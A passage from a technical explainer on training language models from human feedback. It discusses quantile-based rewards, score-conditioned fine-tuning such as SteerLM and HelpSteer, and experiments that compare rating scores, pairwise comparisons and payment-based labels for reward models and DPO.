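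A target for each answer does not always prevent falling probabilities either. In one preference dataset, the better answers had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse ones 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold was 0.77, and the better answers became more likely and the worse ones less likely, as intended. With $\beta$ at 0.01 or below, the threshold was at least 0.95, and both became less likely. The best chat results came from $\beta = 0.0003$, where the model improved quickly but later deteriorated sharply. Matrenok and colleagues advise against such low values for models that must do many different tasks.

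Quantiles become less informative as the policy improves, since nearly all its answers eventually beat the reference model's. Developers can address this by training in rounds and making the latest policy the new reference model each time. The paper shows that two rounds at $\beta = 0.1$ equal one round at 0.05, but the proof assumes that the rewards stay the same, and quantiles change when they are recomputed from the new reference model's answers. QRPO at a given $\beta$ behaves roughly like picking the best of $1/\beta + 1$ answers. With recomputed quantiles, two rounds at 0.1 therefore resemble picking the best of 121 answers (11 × 11), while one round at 0.05 resembles picking the best of 21. A developer who recomputes the quantiles should expect the second round to move the model much further than the equivalence with one round at 0.05 implies.

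## Giving the model the score as part of its input

In the methods described so far, the score determines how strongly training raises or lowers an answer's probability. A developer can instead put each answer's score in the model's input during training, then put the top score there afterwards to request a high-scoring answer.

### The training examples

The rice answers become four training examples. The last row of the table is the input that the developer uses after training.

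| Stage | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Training | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? quality:5 | Answer A |
| Training | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? quality:4 | Answer B |
| Training | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? quality:4 | Answer C |
| Training | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? quality:1 | Answer D |
| Use | How long does cooked rice keep in the fridge? quality:5 | A new answer |

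The loss is the one used in ordinary fine-tuning, with the score $v$ added to the input:

$$L = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, v, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_t$ is the next piece of the answer and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it. The model still practices writing "a month", but only after a 1.

### What a request for a 5 does

If the model fitted the data perfectly, its answers would follow Bayes' rule:

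$$\pi(y \mid x, v) = \frac{P(v \mid x, y)\,P(y \mid x)}{P(v \mid x)}$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is how common the answer is in the training data, $P(v \mid x,y)$ is the chance that a rater gives it the score $v$, and $P(v \mid x)$ is the share of all answers to the prompt that get that score. Suppose the four rice answers are equally common, and raters give a 5 to A 70% of the time, to B and C 25% of the time each, and to D never. A request for a 5 would then produce A 58% of the time and B and C 21% each.

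Conditioning on a score of 5 is the same as drawing answers from the training data until one scores 5. No answer can become more than $1/P(v \mid x)$ times as likely, which is 3.3 times in this example. The nonsense answer E, which started at 0.1% and mistakenly had a very high reward, would therefore rise to only about 0.3% even if raters always gave it a 5, whereas the exact solution of the reinforcement learning objective raised it to 25%. But conditioning can't favor an exceptional answer over others that would also get a 5.

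With unlimited data, fine-tuning on only the answers that scored 5 would give the same result, so any advantage of including the score must come from making better use of limited data. Lower-scored answers give the model more training on the subject. What it learns about the difference between a 3 and a 5 may also help on prompts that have no answer scored 5 in the data.

### SteerLM step by step

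Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, developed this idea into a four-step recipe at NVIDIA.

1. They trained a model to predict scores. Open Assistant, a public collection of rated conversations, supplied seven attributes, including quality, helpfulness, humor and toxicity. The predictor read an answer and wrote a string such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9", with each score between 0 and 9.
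2. They used the predictor to score about 349,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which had no such scores. They also rescored Open Assistant to reduce noise and differences in strictness between raters.
3. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the base model on prompts, score strings and answers, keeping the low-scored answers.
4. They asked this model for answers of quality 9, scored the results with the predictor, and fine-tuned again. Each new example carried the scores that the answer had received, which could differ from the ones requested.

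For the final tests, the team set quality and helpfulness to 9 and everything else to 0. GPT-4 scored the answers to 80 questions, and they expressed each model's total as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's total.

| Version of the 43-billion-parameter model | Share of ChatGPT 3.5's total |
|---|---|
| All Open Assistant answers, no scores | 79.7% |
| Human scores added | 96.2% |
| Extra training on 3,400 top-rated examples | 98.1% |
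| Predicted scores instead of human ones | 102.7% |
| More conversations | 103.7% |
| Training on its own scored answers | 104.2% |

Adding scores produced about two thirds of the total gain. But the version without scores imitated good and bad answers alike, so it was a weak baseline. The comparison doesn't include the same model fine-tuned on only the best answers. Guanaco, a different model with 65 billion parameters, was trained roughly that way and reached 102.4%.

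### The HelpSteer results

*HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) applied the recipe to Llama 2 70B, adding 37,120 answers that people had scored for the same five qualities as in *HelpSteer2*. The model scored 7.54 on MT-bench, compared with 6.29 for fine-tuning without scores, 7.21 for RLHF and 6.98 for the better of two DPO models. RLHF also took about five times as much compute.

These results are weaker evidence for conditioning than they appear, because the team trained the RLHF and DPO models on other datasets, without the HelpSteer labels. When they conditioned the model on only the Open Assistant attributes, it scored 6.90, slightly below the 6.98 that DPO scored when trained on Open Assistant. The lead over DPO therefore seems to come mainly from the HelpSteer labels.

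### Why an answer may not match the requested score

In the toxicity test for *SteerLM*, requesting toxicity levels of 0, 3, 6 and 9 produced average scores of 0.063, 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 from an automatic classifier. Measured toxicity rose with the requested level, but only slightly across the entire scale. In *HelpSteer*, control varied by attribute. Raising the requested verbosity lengthened the average answer from 422 to 1,125 characters, while raising the requested complexity increased the reading level only from grade 8.5 to 9.1.

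The model's answers may not earn the requested score because the loss measures only how well the model predicts answers already in the data. Most words in an answer depend much more on the prompt than on the score, so a model can reach a low loss while making little use of the score. The data may also contain few examples of the combination a developer needs most, such as a difficult prompt with a top-scoring answer.

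The fourth step of *SteerLM* helps only indirectly. If the developer requests a 9 and gets a 6, the next round trains the model on that answer as an example of a 6, but the loss doesn't penalize the model for missing the 9.

### How SteerLM 2.0 addresses this

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang and colleagues trained the model on its own answers to bring it closer to the distribution given by Bayes' rule. An ordinary fine-tuned model supplied $P(y \mid x)$, and a reward model supplied $P(v \mid x,y)$. Because the reward model outputs a single number, they spread probability around that number with a beta distribution. For a predicted score of 3 on the 0-to-4 scale, the standard deviation is about 0.35.

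The original SteerLM model, $Q'$, writes ten answers to each prompt. The target weight of answer $i$ is

$$w_i = \frac{P(v \mid x,y_i)\,P(y_i \mid x)}{Q'(y_i \mid x,v)}.$$

Dividing by $Q'$ corrects for how likely that model is to produce each answer. The model being trained, $Q_\theta$, gives each answer a corresponding weight $b_i = Q_\theta(y_i \mid x,v)/Q'(y_i \mid x,v)$. Training rescales each set of weights to add up to 1, then raises or lowers each answer's log-probability in proportion to $w_i - b_i$.

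Suppose the sample is the four rice answers and the original model is equally likely to write each one, even when the developer asks for a 5. With the rater probabilities from the earlier example, the target weights for A, B, C and D are 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 and 0, while the current weights are all 0.25. Training pushes A up by 0.33, B and C down by 0.04 each, and D down by 0.25. It stops pushing once the model's weights match the targets.

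This method is no longer simple, because each round needed a reward model, a separate language model and 200,000 newly generated answers. The table shows the results for Llama 3 70B.

| Method | MT-bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning without scores | 7.96 | 32.9% | 39.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 29.2% | 42.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 8.13 | 33.2% | 39.9% |
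| SteerLM | 8.17 | 31.1% | 39.3% |
| SteerLM 2.0, one round | 8.24 | 31.1% | 38.8% |
| SteerLM 2.0, two rounds | 8.28 | 29.9% | 39.1% |

SteerLM 2.0 did best on MT-bench, which the team also used to choose among saved versions of each model. On the other two benchmarks, it did no better than fine-tuning without scores. The team trained it for only one set of requested scores, with helpfulness, correctness and coherence at 4 and complexity and verbosity at 2, so the results don't show whether it follows other requests more closely than the original SteerLM.

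The original method helped more when the data varied in quality. Adding scores raised the MT-bench result from 6.75 to 7.44 with Open Assistant data, but only from 7.96 to 8.17 with a more uniform dataset written mostly by a strong model.

### Related methods

Quark (2022) repeatedly generates answers, sorts them into groups by reward, and trains the model on them with a marker in the input for each answer's group. It then generates new answers using the top group's marker. Because the groups depend on rank, the top one always contains examples, even if no answer is very good. The experiments measured toxicity, sentiment and repetition.

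Chain of Hindsight (2023) puts a better and a worse answer in one training text, each labeled in words, so it needs only comparisons. Its tests covered summaries and dialogue. OpenChat (2023) conditions the model on the source of each answer, treating GPT-4's answers as better than GPT-3.5's, and measured performance on chat benchmarks.

Another method, reward-augmented preference data (2024), combines requested scores with DPO. It makes two training pairs from answers A and D: one where the input specifies a score of 5 and A is preferred, and one where it specifies a score of 1 and D is preferred. Unlike plain conditioned fine-tuning, this explicitly trains the model to prefer the answer that matches the requested score. Its tests also used chat benchmarks.

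Recent work has moved conditioning into earlier stages of training. In *Introspective X Training*, Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a judge model rate documents, then put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", before each document. When they fine-tuned on three sets of conversations, the labels raised average benchmark results by 0.8 to 1.7 points. The judge's scores bunched together on carefully selected data, so for one set they had the judge compare conversations instead, fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the comparisons, and divided the resulting scores into the same five labels. This increased the gain on that set from 1.7 to 2.4 points.

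Another experiment conditioned the model on a written critique of one or two sentences. After continued training of a base model on general data, the average score over eight benchmarks was 55.7 with critiques and 53.1 with labels. Most of the difference came from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where critiques scored 18.3 points higher. On the other seven benchmarks, the average advantage was 0.4 points.

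*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) also conditions the model on written comments, which GPT-3.5 generated for the dialogue experiment. The resulting model stayed about as close to the starting model as the DPO-trained model did. The paper's version of SteerLM ended up far from the starting model and produced very improbable text, but it differed from NVIDIA's original recipe, so the result may not apply to the original.

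### Choosing labels and requests

Conditioning lets a developer set several qualities separately. With B and C's separate scores, the same model could learn to write clear, brief answers for a voice assistant and complete ones for food-safety material. But a requested combination of scores works best when the training data contain similar combinations. Correctness and helpfulness have a correlation of 0.94 in *HelpSteer2*, so it contains few answers that are correct but unhelpful. For its final training step, *SteerLM* used only combinations that occurred in the data.

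Top scores can also be rare. Open Assistant, for example, has only 3,400 top-rated examples. Combining the highest scores under one label gives the model more examples to learn from, but lowers the label's standard. Asking for a 6 on a 1-to-5 scale doesn't solve this, because no training example has a score of 6.

The model also learns each score as a category, and NVIDIA's documentation calls SteerLM's labels categorical. The loss would have the same form if "gold", "silver" and "poor" replaced 5, 4 and 1, and it doesn't treat 4 as closer to 5 than to 1. A pretrained model probably knows the order of the digits, but it still has to learn how much answers differ between levels. Treating scores as categories suits an ordinal scale because the developer doesn't have to assume equal steps. However, when a level has few examples, the model learns less about it from neighboring levels than it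 would in regression.

Other text in the prompt can also weaken a score's effect. To prevent this, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, put the controls into a separate part of the model that the conversation can't change. They built on earlier work that labeled training text as good or bad, but replaced those labels with 844 features of the text. They report that their 3-billion-parameter model resisted adversarial prompts that defeated other steering methods. They tested semantic features, so it is an open question whether the design would also make quality scores more reliable.

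### Testing whether the model follows the score

In *SWIM*, Do, Kontak and Sachan (2026) tested this approach, though on student essays instead of chat. They asked models for essays with particular scores for qualities such as content, organization and word choice, then graded the essays with a separate scoring model that they never updated. They measured agreement between requested and obtained scores with quadratic-weighted kappa.

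Instructions alone gave limited control. With descriptions of strong and weak writing, average kappa was 0.51 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.19 for GPT-5.4. Five example essays raised these figures to 0.58 and 0.28. Fine-tuning small open models on real essays and their scores worked much better than prompting those models, and reinforcement learning improved agreement further. The reward was

$$R = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{|\hat s_k-s_k|}{\Delta_k}\right),$$

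where $s_k$ is the requested score for quality $k$, $\hat s_k$ is the obtained score, and $\Delta_k$ is the length of that scale. If the developer asks for a 2 on a 1-to-5 scale and gets a 4, that quality contributes 0.5. An essay that is too good therefore loses as much as one that is too bad.

The same scoring model produced both this reward and the final test scores, so some of the gain from reinforcement learning may come from exploiting that model's errors. Do and colleagues also found that the trained models' weak essays were still too polished.

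For a chat model, the developer should request every score level on the same new prompts and have people score the answers without seeing which level was requested. A judge model can replace the people if it wasn't used in labeling or training. Correlation alone is not enough. Suppose requests for 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 produce answers that score 3.0, 3.2, 3.4, 3.6 and 3.8. The correlation is perfect, but kappa is only 0.36, and a request for a 5 produces an answer that scores below 4.

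When the input includes scores for several qualities, the developer should change one requested score at a time and measure every quality, since asking for a longer answer may also make it less accurate. Generating answers without any score in the input is also a useful test. When Cui and colleagues removed the label while generating answers, their model did about as well as one trained without labels, which is good evidence that the label was causing the improvement.

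## Testing scores against comparisons on matched data

Published comparisons of label formats often change other things at the same time. The model trained on scores may have been trained on different answers, with a different loss, or with a larger labeling budget than the model trained on comparisons. A developer has to keep the rest of the experiment the same to measure the effect of the format itself.

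### What to hold fixed

Both formats need the same prompts and candidate answers. Otherwise one dataset might simply contain better answers or clearer differences.

A fair test of scores against comparisons needs comparable raters as well as matched data, and comparable raters are harder to arrange. If one group of people scores the answers and another compares them, a difference between the groups can look like a difference between the formats. If the same people do both for the same answers, they may make their second judgment agree with their first. To avoid both problems, each rater can score the answers to some prompts and compare the answers to others, with the prompts assigned at random.

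The score and comparison datasets should be matched on money or time, not on the number of labels. Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers how much they would pay for the better answer in each pair, and report that this took roughly 6 to 10% longer than just choosing the better answer. Their 25,000 labels therefore took about as long as 26,500 to 27,500 plain choices, so a fair comparison dataset would include those extra pairs.

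Regression suits scores but not pairwise choices, so the two formats can't always share a loss. Training each format with its usual loss tests the labels and the loss together. To compare only the labels, a developer can convert the scores into winners and losers and use the Bradley-Terry loss for both sets. This discards tied pairs and the sizes of the score differences, so both tests are worth running.

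### Four runs that isolate strength

Whether strength adds anything to direction is a narrower question, and it is easier to test because a graded comparison contains both. The test needs four training runs on the same pairs with the same winners:

1. direction only, with the plain loss
2. a loss that uses the true strengths
3. the same loss as in run 2, with the strengths shuffled among the pairs
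4. the same loss again, with one constant strength for every pair

The table shows the strengths that each run would use for the five decisive rice pairs, taking score differences as the true strengths.

| Pair | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | none | 1 | 3 | 2.4 |
| A over C | none | 1 | 4 | 2.4 |
| A over D | none | 4 | 1 | 2.4 |
| B over D | none | 3 | 1 | 2.4 |
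| C over D | none | 3 | 3 | 2.4 |

Run 2's accuracy minus run 3's measures the value of knowing which preferences are strong, and run 4's minus run 1's measures the effect of changing the loss. Many papers report only runs 1 and 2, so their readers can't separate the two effects. Suppose run 1 reached 75% accuracy, run 2 reached 78%, and runs 3 and 4 both reached 77.5%. A reader who saw only the first two results might credit the whole gain to collecting strengths, when 2.5 of the 3 points came from the loss. The developer could get those 2.5 points without asking raters for anything new.

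The constant's effect depends on the loss. In a margin loss, it requires the same extra separation for every pair. In a squared-error loss on the policy's implicit rewards, it gives every pair the same target, as IPO does. In a scaled loss, it only multiplies all the gradients by the same number. The usual Adam-type optimizers largely cancel this scaling because they divide each update by the recent size of the gradients. Runs 1 and 4 should therefore give nearly equal results, and any difference between them is a rough measure of noise.

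Shuffling the preference strengths should preserve which answer won each pair. If a dataset stores labels from −3 to 3, the developer should shuffle the absolute values and then restore each pair's sign, since shuffling the signed labels would also reverse many preferences. If raters mark coding pairs "much better" more often than other pairs, shuffling across the whole dataset removes that pattern as well as the information about individual pairs. Shuffling within each type of prompt keeps the pattern and tests only the information about individual pairs.

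Each run also needs repeats. If results vary between repeats with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, detecting a 1-point difference takes at least two runs of each setup, and detecting a half-point difference takes eight.

*ResponseRank* includes a control of this kind. In the simulations, the team also trained their method on shuffled response times and concluded that the gain came from the strength signal, not the new loss. The noise tests by Afsharrad and colleagues are similar but don't isolate strength, because their small shifts leave most strong preferences fairly strong and their random labels also change which answer wins.

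### Measuring strength as well as direction

Accuracy on held-out pairs depends only on which answer gets the higher reward, so it can miss a change in the size of the gap between the two rewards. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports on Bradley-Terry reward models trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with the winner and loser swapped in some pairs. The accuracy of a small model, DeBERTa, stayed above 61% with up to 30% of pairs swapped, but swapping about 16% halved its average reward gap. A larger model, Gemma-2-2B, lost half its average gap when about 33% of pairs were swapped.

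The Bradley-Terry formula predicts this pattern. If everyone prefers one answer but 10% of the labels are swapped, the best-fitting reward gap is $\log(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. With 30% swapped, the gap shrinks to about 0.85. The better answer keeps the higher reward until half of the labels are wrong, so this shrinkage matters mainly for training methods that use the size of the gap.

*ResponseRank* proposes a separate measure of strength, the Pearson distance correlation:

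$$\rho = \operatorname{corr}\big(|u(y_1)-u(y_2)|,\; |\hat u(y_1)-\hat u(y_2)|\big),$$

where $u$ is an answer's true value and $\hat u$ is the model's estimate. It ignores which answer wins and checks whether the large gaps are in the right places. Suppose the rice scores of 5, 4, 4 and 1 are the true values, and a reward model outputs 5, 2, 2 and 1. It has the right winner in all five decisive pairs, but over the six pairs its distance correlation is only 0.33, because it puts the big gap below A instead of above D. Real answers have no known true value, so outside simulations a developer has to substitute something else, such as strengths from a fresh group of raters.

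### Scores against choices in 2023

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected both scores and comparisons for the same answers, written by Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model. Thirteen crowdworkers scored single answers from 1 to 7. Another thirteen chose between two answers or marked them equal. The team then checked whether the second group preferred the answer that the first group had scored higher. The table shows the results for 500 pairs, with three people's judgments combined for each format.

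| | Chose "equal" | Chose answer 1 | Chose answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores | 13.3% | 12.4% | 15.1% |
| Answer 1 scored higher | 8.2% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| Answer 2 scored higher | 9.3% | 6.4% | 14.2% |

The two formats agreed on 40.6% of pairs. For about 45% of pairs, one format gave a tie and the other gave a winner, and for 14.2% they gave opposite winners. Both formats gave a winner for 41.5% of pairs, so the winners were opposite in about 34% of those, compared with the 50% expected by chance. In a much larger set of labels from GPT-3.5, the corresponding figure was 38%.

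Much of this may be ordinary disagreement between people, since different raters supplied the two kinds of label. Bansal and colleagues also compared one rater's choices with the majority choice of three others, giving half credit when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. The same rule applied to the table gives 63.1% agreement between scores and choices, so changing the format altered the labels about as much as changing the rater did. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a majority of three should be steadier than one person's choice, so the format may still have had some effect. But pairing scores and choices at random would give about 56% agreement, so the labels were poor in either format.

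This explanation fits another result from the same study, in which people scored both answers while looking at the pair. These scores disagreed with the separately collected ones on 58% of pairs. Scores disagreed with other scores about as often as they disagreed with choices, so using numbers can't be the main cause. Seeing the other answer may change what a rater notices, or the raters may have been inconsistent.

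The reversed pairs also tended to be closer, with an average difference in human scores of 1.28 points, compared with 1.58 for pairs on which the formats agreed. The paper is less clear about why raters favored different answers in the two formats. According to its abstract, people gave denser answers higher scores but cared more about accuracy when comparing. In the example the paper discusses, however, they chose the dense answer when comparing and marked it down when scoring.

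### When the verdict depends on the evaluation

Bansal and colleagues then trained reward models on GPT-3.5's labels, using regression for the scores and the Bradley-Terry loss for the choices. Each reward model picked the best of 64 Alpaca answers to 553 new prompts, and people judged the picks against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. When people chose between the two answers, an ordinary Alpaca answer won 33.9% of the time, the score-trained model's pick 39.2%, and the choice-trained model's pick 45.1%. When people scored the answers separately, the choice-trained model no longer had an advantage.

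| Labels for the reward model | Gain when people chose | Gain when people scored |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Choices | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

These results are noisy, although any one of the evaluations alone would have led to a confident conclusion. With 553 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points, so the six-point lead in the first column is only about twice the standard error of the difference.

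The budgets also differed. The team paid $150 for 24,600 scores and $600 for 46,500 choices, partly because GPT-3.5 judged every pair in both orders. With $150, they could have bought only about 11,600 choices.

Part of the change comes from ties, which count as half a win and pull every win rate towards 50%, so they can shrink a lead but not reverse it. In one test with GPT-3.5 as the judge, the unimproved Alpaca model won 36.9% of the time when the judge chose between answers and 41.9% when it scored them, although the model's answers hadn't changed.

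The result reversed when the reward models were smaller ones built on RoBERTa-Large and GPT-3.5 was the judge. The table also includes a third reward model, which the team trained on scores converted to winners and losers.

| Labels and loss | GPT-3.5 chose | GPT-3.5 scored |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Scores converted to pairs, Bradley-Terry | 45% | 46% |
| Choices, Bradley-Terry | 47.3% | 42.0% |

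The reward models in the second and third rows use the same loss, but each does better when judged in its own format, so the labels must account for much of the effect. But GPT-3.5 was both labeler and judge, so each reward model was trained on GPT-3.5's habits in one format and then judged by GPT-3.5 in that same format. When the team fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected answers, the pattern remained, but the differences were only about one point.

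These models are now very old, and even then GPT-4's scores and choices disagreed on fewer pairs than GPT-3.5's (50% versus 58%). But the lesson about evaluation doesn't depend on Alpaca. A developer should have the final answers judged using both scores and comparisons, preferably by people who didn't supply the training labels, and add checks that don't rely on preferences, such as whether the answer about rice gives the right storage time.

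### Regression and Bradley-Terry on the same answers

Wang and colleagues matched the data more closely in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. The same raters scored two answers and then compared them, and every reward model started from Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench overall and on three of its four categories. "Chat-Hard" tests whether a model can tell a great answer from a good one.

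| Training | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness scores | 93.0% | 84.2% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Plain Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 80.3% | 90.5% | 97.9% |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 91.5% | 78.5% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 92.7% | 83.5% | 93.2% | 96.0% |
| Regression, then plain | 92.7% | 82.9% | 93.7% | 95.4% |
| Regression, then margin | 93.0% | 83.8% | 94.0% | 95.8% |
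| Regression, then scaled | 93.7% | 85.7% | 94.3% | 96.7% |

Regression's lead of 0.3 points over the scaled loss is negligible, since RewardBench has 2,985 tasks and an accuracy of 93% therefore has a standard error of about half a point. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates for each model, tested up to four saved versions from each run, and reported the version with the highest RewardBench score. Choosing the best of up to twelve results on the test itself inflates every reported score and adds noise to the differences between them. Their conclusion that the two formats work about equally well seems right for this dataset.

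The training of the two kinds of model isn't perfectly matched. The Bradley-Terry models made one pass over the 6,766 training pairs left after cleaning, and a second pass made them overfit. The regression models made two passes over the scores, apparently including those for answers in pairs that the cleaning had removed.

The scaled loss scored 1.2 points higher than the plain one, mainly because of gains on Chat-Hard and Safety, since it did worse on Reasoning. The most useful run missing from this experiment is one with the raters' strength judgments shuffled, which would show whether those judgments produced the lead.

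Training on the scores first and then on the comparisons gave the best result. Adding the scores improved performance by 1.0 to 1.5 points over comparisons alone with all three Bradley-Terry losses. This consistency suggests that the scores added something, but the combined models also had more training and a more useful starting point, since they could already produce rewards. Only the version with the scaled loss did better than regression alone. Wang and colleagues then moved that version's weights further in the direction that comparison training had shifted them from the regression model, which raised accuracy to 94.1%.

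In early experiments, Bradley-Terry models trained on pairs made from score differences were "comparatively lackluster" next to those trained on real comparisons. This is a reason to collect comparisons if the plan is to train on pairs, particularly since converting scores would drop many equally scored answers.

The raters had also written their reasons, and the team tested whether these helped. They trained models to read both answers and name the better one. Accuracy was 90.0% when the training text contained only the winner and 88.1% when it also contained the reasons. Both models were less accurate than the plain Bradley-Terry model. The data had fewer than 7,000 pairs, so this result may not generalize to larger collections of reasons.

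RewardBench also has a problem, because GPT-4 decided the right answer for some of the Chat-Hard tasks. The best NVIDIA model was within 2.2 points of the 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model on the subsets with human labels, but 11 to 19 points behind on those with GPT-4 labels. Skywork's training data included GPT-4 judgments, which may explain the difference.

### From reward models to conversational models

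A better reward model is useful only if it leads to better answers. Wang and colleagues trained the same Llama model with three versions of DPO, one for each Bradley-Terry loss, and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and proximal policy optimization (PPO), long the standard choice for RLHF. Both reinforcement learning algorithms used the 94.1% reward model.

| Training | MT-bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
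|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Plain DPO | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |
| Margin DPO | 8.58 | 41.1% | 52.6% |
| Scaled DPO | 8.74 | 41.0% | 52.9% |
| PPO | 8.74 | 43.8% | 58.6% |
| REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6% | 85.0% |

Preference strength made no detectable difference to DPO. The three versions are within 0.3 points of each other on Arena-Hard, where the margin of error is nearly ±3 points, and within 0.7 points on AlpacaEval, where the standard error is about 1.7. All three scored below the untrained model on Arena-Hard, although that gap is also within the error. Scaled DPO is the paper's preferred version because of its MT-bench score, but the team had also used MT-bench to choose among saved versions of each model.

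The choice of algorithm had a far larger effect. REINFORCE beat every version of DPO by more than 30 points on Arena-Hard. Its answers were 46% longer than those of plain DPO, which may have inflated its Arena-Hard result, but it also led by over 16 points on the length-controlled benchmark. A developer with this dataset would have gained much more from generating new answers during training than from adding strengths to DPO. The experiment can't show how much the scores contributed to REINFORCE's success, because both reinforcement learning runs used the reward model trained on both kinds of label.

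### Labels in units of money

These studies use ordinal scores and graded comparisons, so they can't test the claim that cardinal labels allow better trade-offs between prompts. Whitfill and Slocum collected data for that purpose. Five labelers judged over 25,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. For some pairs, they stated the most they would hypothetically pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. For others, they gave the improvement a value relative to a reference improvement worth 1. The dataset mixes both kinds of value, and each labeler's values are divided by their standard deviation.

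Like the standardized scores discussed earlier, that division makes the labelers comparable only if they labeled similar pairs. Each training pair also had just one labeler. On a small shared set, the labelers agreed about 67% of the time.

Some of the paper's checks of its labels are weaker than they seem. It gives two examples, with values of 6.34 and 0.13. The worse "answer" in the first is "#NAME?", a spreadsheet error message, so the label probably reflects a fault in the data file and not a difference between two models' answers. Bradley-Terry's logistic assumption applies to the variation among raters' choices on one pair. Differences in value across thousands of pairs can have any distribution, so the non-logistic distribution of payments isn't evidence against Bradley-Terry, as the paper suggests it is.

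A third check compares how well two trained models predicted payments on new pairs. One used DPO, which was trained without the payments, and the other used cardinal DPO (CDPO), which was trained to minimize squared error in predicting them. CDPO's squared error was 56% lower, but it could have beaten DPO on this measure by learning only the average payment, even if the payments had been shuffled among the pairs. Run 3 would settle whether CDPO learned more than that average.

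#### Choosing between two models

The first experiment by Whitfill and Slocum, the small test mentioned earlier, is the most convincing of the three. CDPO picked whichever of two models the labeler preferred in 90.3% of 401 cases, and DPO did so in 83.3%. The two models differed on only three prompts, and training set only one number, $\theta$, the probability of using the first model's answers.

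In 48 cases, the two methods picked different models. CDPO was right in 91.7% of these and DPO in 33.3%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods got credit when the labeler had no preference. That must have happened in 12 cases. In the remaining 36, CDPO was right 32 times and DPO 4 times.

CDPO changes the loss as well as the labels, but in this experiment a short calculation rules out the loss as the explanation. Suppose each model always gives the same answer to a prompt. Let $s_i$ be 1 if the labeler prefers the first model's answer to prompt $i$ and −1 otherwise, let $w_i$ be the payment, and write $g = \beta\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}$. CDPO then minimizes

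$$\sum_{i=1}^{3} (s_i g - w_i)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad g = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=1}^{3} s_i w_i.$$

So CDPO picks the model with the larger total payment. If every payment were the same, as in run 4, it would pick whichever model won two of the three prompts, as DPO does. The extra correct choices must come from differences in the payments.

This result directly demonstrates the problem behind the impossibility theorem and shows how large it is in one setting. Counting wins was enough in most cases. However, the same people gave the payments and the final verdicts, and they may have added up their own figures before deciding between the models. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several designs and expanded the one that looked promising, so a repeat with new labelers would be valuable.

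#### Training with simulated payments

In the second experiment, a reward model replaced the labelers and scored pairs of answers from UltraFeedback. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model then learned either from the exact difference in reward (CDPO) or only from which answer scored higher (DPO). The CDPO model ended with a 50% higher average reward than the DPO model, mainly because it did better on pairs with large differences. After 2,000 training steps, it was already ahead of the DPO model at 14,000 steps.

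The same reward model supplied the labels and graded the results, so CDPO trained on the exact quantity the test measured, without noise, and could exploit the reward model's errors. Whitfill and Slocum infer that cardinal labels would still be better with a tenth of the data. Their step counts support a factor of seven, not ten, and only for labels that are never wrong, while real payments from five people are much noisier.

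#### Training with real payments

The third experiment repeated the training with the real labels. The table shows how often each model favored the preferred answer in new pairs, and its win rate on Arena-Hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged how important each difference was and whether it concerned substance or style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
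| All pairs, weighted by importance | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Differences of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Differences of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

CDPO did better on the pairs that mattered more and worse on style, which is the trade-off it is meant to make. The differences are small. The paper correctly reports almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but that is roughly 30 wins against 19 on 500 prompts, and a difference of that size could be chance. On three knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, the models were within 0.4 points of each other.

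A larger concern is that both models were right on only about half of the pairs, which is close to chance. The results also varied greatly with $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO was right on 65.0% of pairs and DPO on 50.0%. At 0.25, both were right on 34.0%, far below chance, which suggests a fault in the training or the measurement. The paper presents these results as a sign of robustness because CDPO never did worse than DPO. They would be more persuasive if DPO had clearly learned something in at least one setting.

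The loss changed along with the labels here too, and no simple calculation can separate their effects in a full training run. The experiment lacks two controls, CDPO with constant payments and CDPO with shuffled payments.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Several later studies report gains from preference strength, but they compare methods that use strength against methods that use only which answer was preferred. They don't test scores collected on single answers, so they neither confirm nor contradict the near-tie between scores and comparisons in *HelpSteer2-Preference*.

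The clearest of them is *ResponseRank*, where agreement among raters helped but the preference strengths they stated made no significant difference. The second finding is consistent with the three nearly identical DPO results and with Meta's decision to drop the margin, which Lambert reports.

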